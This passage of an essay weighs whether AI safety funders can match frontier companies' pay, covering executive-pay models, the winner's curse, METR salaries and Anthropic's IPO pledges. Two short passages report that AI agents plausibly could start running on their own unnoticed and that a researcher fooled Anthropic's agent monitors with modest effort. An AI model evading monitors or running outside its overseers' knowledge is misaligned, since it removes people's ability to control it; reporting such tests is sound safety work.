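So if one company doubles in size while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay goes up by about 26%. If all the companies double in size, all their chief executives' pay doubles. On this account, the sixfold rise in executive pay between 1980 and 2003 matches the sixfold rise in the value of large companies.

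*CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, later tested the model on the financial crisis. Company values fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009 and executive pay fell by 28%; over the next two years values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. But the model fails for the decades before 1970, when executive pay hardly moved, and other economists think that executives get weak boards to pay them more than they are worth. Gabaix and Landier concede that this is probably most relevant to outliers, whereas their model describes average pay. Nine-figure offers to researchers are outliers too. The model explains why pay could be so high, but doesn't show that any particular offer was sensible.

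### What else the money buys

A company may also want the researcher for what she knows about a competitor. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which relies mostly on anonymous or pseudonymous sources, Chinese AI companies are bidding for training "recipes", meaning knowledge of how large to make a model, how to mix its data, which training route to take and which tricks matter. People learn this through expensive failures, and one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. A headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and costliest stage of building a model. Ng also mentions insight into a competitor's technology as a reason for Meta to pay so much. The advantage doesn't last, because the next person to leave takes the recipe to another company. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job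 interviews, so a company can learn part of a recipe without hiring them.

A company may also pay to keep a researcher from joining a rival. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two competing companies that could each buy a start-up for its staff. It finds that a company may buy the start-up mainly to pre-empt its rival, even when the purchase would lose money in isolation, and that talent can end up in the wrong place as a result. Suppose a researcher would add $40 million to one company's value, but would cost it $70 million in lost business if she joined its rival. The company can bid up to $110 million for her, including $70 million just to keep her from the rival. 宁 thinks the large AI companies generally set their offers this way, by asking what they would lose if a competitor got the person.

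The best evidence of hiring to weaken a competitor comes from China. An employee of one large company told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in a report republished by 华尔街见闻, that the company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and approached each of them. If they wouldn't come, it encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to help find investors. That offer makes sense only if weakening the competitor was a goal in itself. ByteDance, a frequent target, reportedly keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that losing one does less damage. There is no comparable evidence about Meta's motives, and it had an obvious need for better researchers after the poor reception of Llama 4.

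Famous researchers also attract other researchers. Amy Anton, who recruits AI staff for the venture capital firm Lightspeed, compared them to star quarterbacks in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, but she warned that a public contest for stars can make existing staff feel undervalued. In the same article, Zuckerberg says that having the most computing power per researcher helps Meta recruit. If so, Meta's computing power makes researchers easier to hire as well as more valuable to the company.

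Data on ordinary hiring suggest that this snowball effect is modest. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. In the United States, a company that had attracted 10% more AI workers in the past later attracted about 10.5% more, compared with 10% if the effect were purely proportional. Part of that may reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are rather than the pull of earlier recruits. The data count all AI workers equally, so they could miss a much stronger pull from a few stars, but they provide no evidence of an effect large enough to justify a large share of a $100 million offer.

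Finally, hiring is faster than training. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Washington Post that people take years to acquire the necessary skills, so a company that needs them this year has to hire people who already have them. While a company waits, its equipment loses value. Meta's depreciation and amortisation, for example, came to about $51 million a day in 2025. In China, one AI company offered graduates a signing bonus of three months' pay if they started within a week, two months' pay if they started within two weeks, and nothing if they started after three.

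The value of speed depends on whether the first company to succeed takes most of the market. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the Post for the same article that this was unclear. He said that someone who could raise Meta's profits by 10% (over $6 billion on its 2024 results) would be underpaid at $100 million. But because nobody knew how transformative AI would be, he didn't think it was obvious whether the researchers were overpaid or underpaid.

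### The winner's curse

The companies might also have overestimated how much these researchers were worth. When several bidders compete for something of uncertain value, whoever overestimates it most is likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three oil engineers who wondered why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little. Each company's experts estimated how much oil a site held. Even if the estimates were right on average, the highest was usually too high, and the company with that estimate won the rights.

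Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars that each held $8 worth of coins or paper clips. Their average guess of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three to five bidders usually made money, whereas groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction. Participants bid more aggressively when they had more competitors, although they should have bid more cautiously, because outbidding more people is stronger evidence of having guessed too high.

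Unlike an oil site, a researcher has a current employer who has seen them work. Thaler discusses a similar problem, in which a buyer bids for a company whose shares are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. The shares would be worth 50% more under the buyer's management, and only the seller knows their true value. A bid of $60 succeeds only if the shares are worth $60 or less, so the shares it buys are worth $30 on average, or $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Any other positive bid also loses money on average, yet over 90% of participants made one.

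If OpenAI knows which of its staff are best and fights hardest to keep them, Meta will tend to hire the others. Altman claimed that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers, which would fit this pattern if true.

Professional sport is the closest real market, and the evidence there is mixed. Thaler cites a study that found baseball teams overpaid for free agents, who can sign with any team. *The Existence and Persistence of a Winner's Curse*, a reassessment with better measures of performance, found that the earliest free agents did not lose their teams money on average, although the teams hadn't allowed enough for risk. In American football, Thaler and Cade Massey found that the top picks in the annual draft of new players tended to disappoint (Michigan Public, 2025). Sports teams have detailed statistics on every player, while AI companies have far less information about the researchers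 they bid for. The early departures from Meta are consistent with overbidding, but Meta may have expected to lose some recruits and still come out ahead.

### What can we learn from the winning price?

Suppose Meta expects to gain $200 million from hiring a researcher for four years, and OpenAI expects to gain $120 million from keeping her. They raise their offers in turn, each knowing the other's latest, and she cares only about money. OpenAI stops at $120 million, and Meta hires her for slightly more.

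An observer would learn from this that OpenAI valued her at about $120 million and that Meta valued her at least as much. If Meta had valued her at $1 billion, the price would have been the same. If OpenAI had run out of money and nobody else had bid, Meta might have hired her for $4 million. So the price is roughly what the second-highest bidder would pay, rather than a measure of her worth to employers in general.

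Researchers also have preferences about where they work. If she liked OpenAI enough to need an extra $30 million to leave, Meta would have to pay about $150 million for the same person. Before either company called, she might have been happy to do alignment research at a nonprofit for $2 million over four years. The bidding couldn't reveal that, because no one asked her.

In practice, employers make offers in private, so Meta has to guess how high OpenAI will go and may guess badly. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil rights, the winning sealed bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, so the winners could have saved more than half a billion dollars had they known what the others would bid. A reported $100 million offer could likewise be far above what any other company would have paid.

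A company's decision not to bid is also evidence of how much it values someone. Gabaix and Landier point out that if a company worth $25 billion won't pay $25 million more for a better chief executive, it must expect him to raise its value by less than 0.1%. Apple let Ruoming Pang go without a counter-offer, so by the same reasoning it presumably valued keeping him at less than Meta's reported offer of $200 million or more, unless it was worried that his colleagues would all ask for raises.

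### An outside offer is still a real cost

Knowing why Meta made a $120 million offer is little help to a safety funder who wants to hire that researcher afterwards. If she accepts $2 million from the nonprofit instead, she gives up $118 million, whether Meta wanted to use its chips better, wanted to damage OpenAI, or miscalculated.

Turning down Meta has a cost even if she prefers alignment work and is entirely altruistic. She could take the job and donate half of the $118 million, which would pay for 118 researcher-years of alignment work at $500,000 a year. A funder who wants her to refuse Meta needs to believe that her research would do more good than the donation, or that her work at Meta would do serious harm by speeding up capabilities. Both may be true in some cases, but the funder can't ignore the offer just because commercial rivalry produced it.

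Large offers can also raise the pay of people who never receive one. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a small fraction of companies start overpaying their executives, the pay of all executives can rise by a large amount, because every other company must compete with those salaries. 华尔街见闻 reports that colleagues at one Chinese AI company learned over dinner that a researcher who had left had raised his pay from 1 million to 3 million yuan, and everyone at the table began to rethink what they were worth. A year later, nobody found 3 million surprising. New recruits also use one company's offer to bargain with the next.

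So step 3 of the argument from salaries, the claim that safety funders can't pay such prices, is strongest for the small group of people who hold a nine-figure offer and would otherwise accept it. A funder has to compete with an offer only while it is open, which for some OpenAI staff was a matter of hours. 宁 expects the premium to shift once another skill becomes the bottleneck, and to shrink if the companies run short of cash. Amazon's capital spending in 2026 already nearly exceeded its operating cash flow. A funder who can wait a few years might be able to hire the same person for much less, provided that the alignment research can also wait.

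### Which parts of the price carry over to alignment research?

The value of working with a lot of computing power carries over only partly to alignment research. An alignment researcher at a nonprofit has only the nonprofit's computers, and if people and experiments are strong complements, she will be much less productive there than at a frontier company. But if she publishes a method that OpenAI and Google then use on their largest models, its benefit depends on the size of their systems, not on the $5 million budget that produced it. The nonprofit receives none of that value as income, so a foundation has to pay her out of a fixed budget, while Meta can pay a researcher out of the money she saves it.

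In principle, a funder who thinks the whole future is at stake should be willing to pay a lot for a slightly better alignment researcher, by the same reasoning that makes Ana valuable to the larger company. But Ana earned nine figures only when a second rich company wanted her, and safety funders have little reason to bid against each other, because a researcher who leaves one foundation for another foundation's grantee is still doing alignment research. Pay for skills that are useful only for alignment could therefore stay far below their marginal value. Pay will rise when frontier companies want the same people, whether for capabilities research or for their own alignment teams.

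A respected researcher could also attract others to alignment research, as one does to a company. Speed matters if alignment methods have to be ready before far more capable systems are. Knowing how a frontier company trains its models would help a researcher design methods that work in practice, although a funder gains nothing from keeping that knowledge secret.

Paying to keep a researcher from a competitor is mostly a matter of commercial rivalry. The nearest equivalent for a safety funder would be paying someone to stop doing capabilities research, which would do little good if the company could replace her. Any overpayment due to the winner's curse is a mistake, and a funder who used the winning bid to judge what talent is worth would repeat that mistake. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of any offer reflects each of these motives, so a funder can't work out the price of an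 equally good alignment researcher by applying a discount to $100 million.

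## What are alignment researchers paid, and who pays them?

A funder can get a better estimate from what employers already pay for alignment research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the most informative example, because it advertises its salaries and its chief executive has said that it can't find enough people. METR tests the most advanced AI systems and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Some of this work measures capabilities, and some is alignment research, such as finding out whether a model that could cause a catastrophe would be likely to do so.

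### What METR pays

In March 2026, METR offered researchers $285,548–$503,116 a year in its *Member of Technical Staff* posting. In another version, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR said this was base salary only and that it was open to paying "much higher" sums to very experienced and exceptional researchers.

Other technical jobs at METR pay similar amounts. On its job board, METR (2026) offered $285,548–$428,581 for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience. In late August, it offered $402,048–$578,583 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, who would investigate security incidents inside frontier companies. The bottom of that range is 41% above the bottom of the research range, so METR raises its pay when it needs an unusual skill.

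Both ends of METR's advertised salary range for researchers rose by about 80% between an older posting and the one in March 2026. The older posting, probably from late 2023 because it describes Anthropic's first safety policy as recent, offered $158,000–$276,000. At some point between the two, the job site Rise listed a range of $257,795–$450,885. In a 2023 notice, METR called its pay competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". Its current *Careers* page promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", along with benefits such as matching retirement contributions up to 8% of salary.

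Other American nonprofits, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, must report the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff in annual tax returns. But the returns come out many months after the year they cover, so they're a poor guide to current pay when salaries are rising this fast. Fortune noted in 2024 that government agencies can't match private salaries, and that presumably includes the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government.

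### What companies add in shares

METR's claim about base salaries seems roughly right. Shibu (2025), in *AI Startup TML From Ex-OpenAI Exec Mira Murati Pays $500,000*, reports salaries from visa filings for the first quarter of 2025. OpenAI paid 29 technical employees an average of $292,115, and Anthropic paid 14 an average of $387,500. Thinking Machines Lab paid three employees $450,000 and one $500,000. The midpoint of METR's research salary range in 2026 was about $394,000. The comparison is rough because METR's figures are a year newer and the filings cover a few dozen foreign hires without separating safety staff from everyone else.

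The biggest difference in pay is in shares, which METR can't offer. If a METR researcher on $400,000 moved to Anthropic for the same salary plus the average award of promised shares there (about $4.5 million over roughly two years), she would earn about $2.6 million a year, or 6.5 times as much. With only a quarter of that award, she would still earn about $960,000, more than double her METR pay. Anthropic doesn't publish a separate figure for its alignment researchers, who might earn more or less than the average employee.

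Pay for alignment researchers depends heavily on whether the employer can award shares. An experienced researcher earns roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year at a well-funded American nonprofit, which has no shares to award, and could plausibly earn $1 million to several million at a frontier company whose shares have done well. Both figures are far below the nine-figure offers of 2025.

### What universities pay

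Universities train most of the people METR and the companies want to hire. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on their pay. The paper matches researchers' publications to their confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau, and so follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who had stopped publishing. It counts someone as an AI researcher if they had published more in AI and adjacent topics than in any other field.

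The pay needed to be in the top 1% of these researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew about fivefold, from roughly $300,000 to $1.5 million. For scientists in general, the same gap grew by only 75%. The industry figures probably understate the difference, because they leave out unexercised share options and any later rise in the value of employees' shares.

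Average academic pay in AI was $87,000 in 2021, 22% less than in 2001 after adjusting for inflation. Much of that fall may be due to the field's rapid growth, which brought in more doctoral students and part-time teachers. Their earnings pull the average down, so $87,000 does not represent a professor's salary.

The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2025 bidding war. They show that a large gap existed before Meta's campaign, but not how large it is now.

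| Employer | Job | Date | Pay per year, without unvested shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
| METR | Incident investigation | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 | None |
| OpenAI | Technical staff of all kinds | Early 2025 | $292,115 on average | Extra; company-wide average of $1.5 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Technical staff of all kinds | Early 2025 | $387,500 on average | Extra; company-wide average of about $2.2 million a year in 2026 |
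| American universities | AI researchers, including some students | 2021 | $87,000 on average | None |

### Why can't METR hire enough people?

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in August 2026 that the main bottleneck in AI safety research was people rather than money, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). She wanted to make her team many times larger and could raise the money, but there weren't enough people to hire. METR had 35 employees at the time. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited the questions they could study, especially about how AI systems reason internally, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold.

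METR's finances support Barnes's account. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) still asked donors for money and estimated that each of the organisation's main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. After the August interview, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That would pay 35 people $400,000 each for five years.

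But METR was still hiring. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a series of hires, including researchers from top doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. The two accounts were also meant for different readers, since a progress report reassures donors that their money is being used, while an interview about a shortage might persuade somebody to apply. Both can be accurate if METR was growing steadily but far more slowly than Barnes wanted.

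Her remark could mean that the people METR needs barely exist, so no salary would produce many more of them. That would support the idea that alignment research needs new exceptional people. Or it could mean that they exist but earn too much elsewhere to accept what METR pays, in which case alignment research would need more money, or at least a different way of spending what it has.

Some of METR's requirements suggest that qualified researchers are scarce. METR wants people who reliably notice subtle flaws in a method and can turn a confusing question into a useful experiment. It tests candidates on sample work and usually invites them to a trial of about two days. Higher pay can't quickly produce more people who pass, and hiring them from Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute doesn't enlarge the field.

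But much of METR's demand was for more common skills. In the spring of 2026 it was mainly hiring people to run its evaluations. Its job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, lists strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail as requirements, and good research judgement only as "nice to have". The pay still went up to about $503,000. Frontier companies employ many engineers with these skills.

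Some of them also seem to be worried about AI. 金融界 reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter warning that AI development might outrun human control. If 3% of the signers had joined METR, it would have more than doubled in size. Not all would have been suitable, and some presumably thought they could do more good from inside a company, but very likely at least 3% could have done the work.

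METR's president, Chris Painter, said that more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation. He also acknowledged that METR's salaries are about as high as the companies' but that it has no shares to offer. The available evidence fits the second explanation better for engineers, but it doesn't settle the question for the researchers METR finds hardest to replace.

One reason METR doesn't offer new hires more may be that it would then have to raise everyone's pay. For example, if it paid 35 people $400,000 each, its payroll would be $14 million. If it then hired ten more people at $600,000 each, their colleagues would probably object to earning less. Paying all 45 people $600,000 would bring the total to $27 million, so the ten new hires would cost an extra $13 million, or $1.3 million each. An employer in this position can sensibly leave vacancies unfilled rather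 than raise its offer, even if it has money in the bank.

Whether the shortage is of "people, not money" also depends on salaries. At its present salaries, METR is short of people. If it paid each person $2.6 million a year, to match an average package at Anthropic, its $71 million would cover only 27 people for a year, and money would become the limit again.

Nonprofits have some advantages that don't depend on pay. American companies usually have to enter a lottery for the visas they use to hire skilled foreign workers, but METR is exempt. Akcigit and colleagues found that more than half of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad, so the exemption could help many candidates. METR's lowest research salary is also more than three times the academic average in their data. Most recruits from doctoral programmes would therefore get a large raise, while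 an established researcher at a company would have to take a large pay cut. This helps explain why METR can recruit from doctoral programmes more easily than it can expand to many times its size.

### Who pays?

METR is funded mostly by donations. It lists as supporters the Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large grant, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

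This rule protects METR from the suspicion that it goes easy on its donors, but it is expensive because it excludes some of the people who might have been most willing to give. Frontier companies have made many of their employees rich, and some of those employees care enough about AI safety to donate to it.

China, by contrast, has hardly any AI safety donors. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had almost nowhere to do it. China has 539 billionaires, but a 2016 law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard to fund independent organisations. ChinaTalk concludes that lack of money is a greater obstacle there than lack of concern. Where the jobs don't exist, even a modest salary could bring people into the field, so Barnes's remark applies only to places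 that already have donors.

### Does company money drain alignment research or finance it?

An alignment researcher who joins a company's safety team still does alignment research, and donors no longer have to pay her. If a company employs 100 such researchers at $2.6 million a year each, it spends $260 million a year on the field, more than three times what METR raised in six months, and foundations don't have to give up funding other causes to cover it.

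Company researchers also have access to models that outsiders often can't see. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information. METR says that this access let it drop caveats that had weakened earlier assessments. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, but could not yet have hidden a large operation of this kind from an active investigation. An employee of one of these companies can often start studying such models without first negotiating for access, and she can help fix the flaws she finds, whereas METR can only report them.

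The first drawback of working for an AI company is a loss of independence. Barnes told Business Insider that she realised while working at OpenAI that the world needed an organisation outside the companies that was free to judge them. A company researcher may be honest, but she depends on her employer for her salary, her computers and shares that could lose value if she publishes bad news. Regulators and the public therefore have good reason to want a second opinion.

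The second is that much of what company researchers learn may stay private. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those who joined industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year and wrote about 65% fewer papers. They obtained about 530% more patents, though from a very low base, and earned 63% more. The two groups had been on similar paths before they moved, which makes it more likely that the new jobs caused these differences. By 2019, industry employed 68% of AI researchers but produced only about a third of AI papers.

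These results may overstate the problem for alignment research, because they cover every kind of AI work and only moves between 2004 and 2018, before today's alignment teams existed. A company has a reason to keep a better training method secret, but much less reason to hide a better way of detecting deception, since publishing it might improve the company's reputation. Companies do have a reason to hide evidence that their own models behave badly. Some of the incidents METR analysed for its risk report were ones that companies had reported privately, so at least some relevant evidence had not been public.

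The third drawback is that a company can close a team whenever it likes. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Less than a year later both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote when he left that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Donors can withdraw support too, but a nonprofit with many donors depends less on any one of them. But Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue his alignment work. When several companies want alignment researchers, closing one team doesn't necessarily remove its members from the field.

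A professor who leaves a university for industry takes her own work with her and stops training students, some of whom might have become alignment researchers. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as companies draw professors and students away from universities, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry within five years, and that young researchers were the most likely to leave. METR also draws people away from universities when it recruits from doctoral programmes, although its researchers publish their results.

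### Can outsiders work inside the companies?

In 2026 some companies began to let outside researchers work on their premises, which could give them the access of a company job without a company salary. Earlier that year, a METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

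In a later, broader arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

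OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The post argues that the agreements are welcome but fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

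These arrangements weaken the case for leaving alignment research to company teams, because they show that researchers can study a company's internal models without being on its payroll. But they depend on the companies' continued permission, and six people are very few compared with a company's own staff. METR still has to find and pay these researchers, so embedded work increases demand for the people Barnes says are in short supply.

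The value of a hire to a funder depends partly on where the researcher would otherwise have worked. If a foundation pays $1 million a year to hire someone from Anthropic's alignment team, she becomes independent of the company and may publish more, but the field gains a person only if Anthropic replaces her with someone from outside it. The same $1 million adds more if it brings in a capabilities researcher or a doctoral student who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work. It is also easier to justify for work that a company can't credibly do for itself, such as investigating its own accidents.

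## Could philanthropic funders match the companies' offers?

The largest safety funder, Coefficient Giving, could already match a few of the companies' highest offers. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Paying one researcher $100 million for a year would have taken 60% of the 2024 total, but would take no more than a tenth of the total expected for 2026.

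These totals overstate Coefficient's annual spending on alignment research because they include security and training, and some of the grants last several years. Redwood Research's latest grant, for example, is more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving will lead a large programme of rigorous alignment research. That sum would pay one researcher $100 million a year for about 19 months.

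The other established funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gives tens of millions of dollars a year across all its causes. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that the fund may pay late while it reorganises. Schmidt Sciences started its AI safety programme with $10 million, and the British-led Alignment Project opened with a little over £15 million. None of them could pay one person $100 million for a year on budgets like these.

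The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is potentially a far larger funder than any of these. It owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $220 billion when investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion in early 2026. But most of its wealth is in those shares, which it would have to sell or borrow against to pay salaries. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", a much broader category than alignment research.

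### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the closing price, up from $965 billion in May. Other reports valued it at $1.5 trillion or more, presumably because they counted more of the shares that staff and investors are still due to receive.

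The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the $83 price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders held about 1.7 billion shares before the listing and sold a little over 23 million in it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares. It was worth about $130 billion at the end of the first day. The shares fell 13% on the second day, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. That reduced the pledge's value by about $17 billion, roughly twice what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

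Staff have made pledges too. About half of them take part in a programme that adds to their gifts of shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer employees. Pledging also brings influence, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because the company gives staff special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund.

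| Money | Approximate value | How firm is it? | Who chooses the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Committed to named grantees | Coefficient and its donors |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | A promise, apparently without legal force | Each founder |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Depends on staff carrying them out | Each employee |
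| Anthropic's additions to staff gifts | $53 billion | Shares reserved, but due only when staff give | Each employee |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | Subject to shareholders' approval when announced | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220 billion in early 2026 | Shares it already owns | The foundation |

UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates for staff pledges, the company's additions and the fund. The reserve for staff gifts is the firmest of Anthropic's promises, since the company has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before 30 September. But Faisal notes that nobody had yet given away any of the $156 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then put them into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts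 whose holders recommend grants. A gift to such a fund is irrevocable, but the money can stay there for years.

At $95 a share, the four Anthropic sums add up to about $284 billion, assuming none of the founders' shares are also counted in the staff pledges. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that much of it would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where donations do the most good. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, describes wild animal charities preparing for the same windfall. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on workers as its main example of what the company's fund might address.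 The fund will also be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it would be an awkward source of money for researchers meant to judge Anthropic independently.

If 5% of the $284 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $1.4 billion a year, somewhat more than Coefficient's current commitments. At 20%, it would receive $5.7 billion a year. Either amount could pay for some nine-figure contracts.

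### Donors' wealth and researchers' pay rise together

Much of this new wealth consists of shares in the companies that donors would have to outbid. Suppose an Anthropic researcher has $4 million of unvested shares, and a nonprofit has to replace them to hire her. If Anthropic's share price doubles, the founders' pledge doubles to $224 billion, but her unvested shares also double to $8 million, so the donors can hire no more people like her than before. If the nonprofit also has to match her salary, the donors gain a little, because her salary doesn't double with the shares.

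A higher share price helps more with hiring people whose pay doesn't depend on it, such as professors and staff at other nonprofits. It could also help with hiring from a rival whose value has risen less, but the gain may be small because the AI companies' valuations have tended to rise together.

Donors could make their wealth less dependent on AI valuations by selling their Anthropic shares early and holding cash or other investments. If AI valuations then collapsed, researchers' unvested shares would lose value while the donors' money kept most of its value, and researchers the donors couldn't afford before might become cheap to hire. Donors who kept all their wealth in Anthropic shares would lose most of their money just as those researchers became available.

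The field suddenly lost funding in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed and the charitable fund he financed collapsed with it. Some people had already left their jobs to start projects they expected the fund to support. A nonprofit that promises a researcher $25 million a year for four years therefore needs the money in hand or a donor who can guarantee it, not just a pledge of volatile shares.

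### Fifty people at $100 million a year

In 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong tried to estimate how much money AI safety could absorb if donors became far richer. In the most optimistic case, funders could hire 50 extremely talented people at $100 million a year, which the writer took to be Meta's price, and about 200 more junior people at $10 million:

50 × $100 million + 200 × $10 million = $5 billion + $2 billion = $7 billion a year.

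The writer wasn't recommending this and thought there were much better uses for donations at the time. The post lists the salaries alongside other ways to spend very large sums, such as computing power for outside researchers. The writer also doubted whether high pay would attract the right people.

The programme would cost about seven times as much a year as Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, which would fund the programme for about 14 months. Over ten years the programme would cost $70 billion, or 63% of the founders' pledge at the listing price. The founders could afford that if they gave it most of their pledge, but no existing safety funder could.

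The assumed prices are probably higher than the companies' 2025 offers. If 50 people cost $62.5 million a year each, as Matt Deitke reportedly did, and 200 cost $5 million, the middle of the Financial Times range for senior researchers, the total falls to about $4.1 billion. If only five people needed $62.5 million and the other 245 accepted $5 million, it would be about $1.5 billion. That is still more than Coefficient's commitments for a whole year, but the money from Anthropic could cover it, or very nearly, even in the scenario where just 5% goes to AI safety. However, the writer expected prices to rise as the companies became more valuable.

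Coefficient could match the companies' offers for a few people in 2026, but not for 50. A small fraction of the AI founders' wealth would be enough for 50, if the founders chose to spend it that way and their shares kept their value. This weakens step 3 of the argument from salaries, which says that safety funders can't pay such prices.

### One high salary raises the others

Offering someone a high salary also costs more than the salary itself if colleagues then expect raises, which may be why METR doesn't offer new hires more. Nonprofits' tax returns make a very large salary hard to keep secret for long.

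Suppose an organisation employs 40 researchers at $500,000 each, a payroll of $20 million a year. It hires a famous researcher for $5 million, and the others then insist on $1 million each. The payroll rises to $45 million, so hiring one person has added $25 million a year, of which $20 million goes to people who already worked there. With that $25 million, the organisation could have hired 50 researchers at the old salary, if it could find them. Each ordinary hire after that will also cost $1 million a year.

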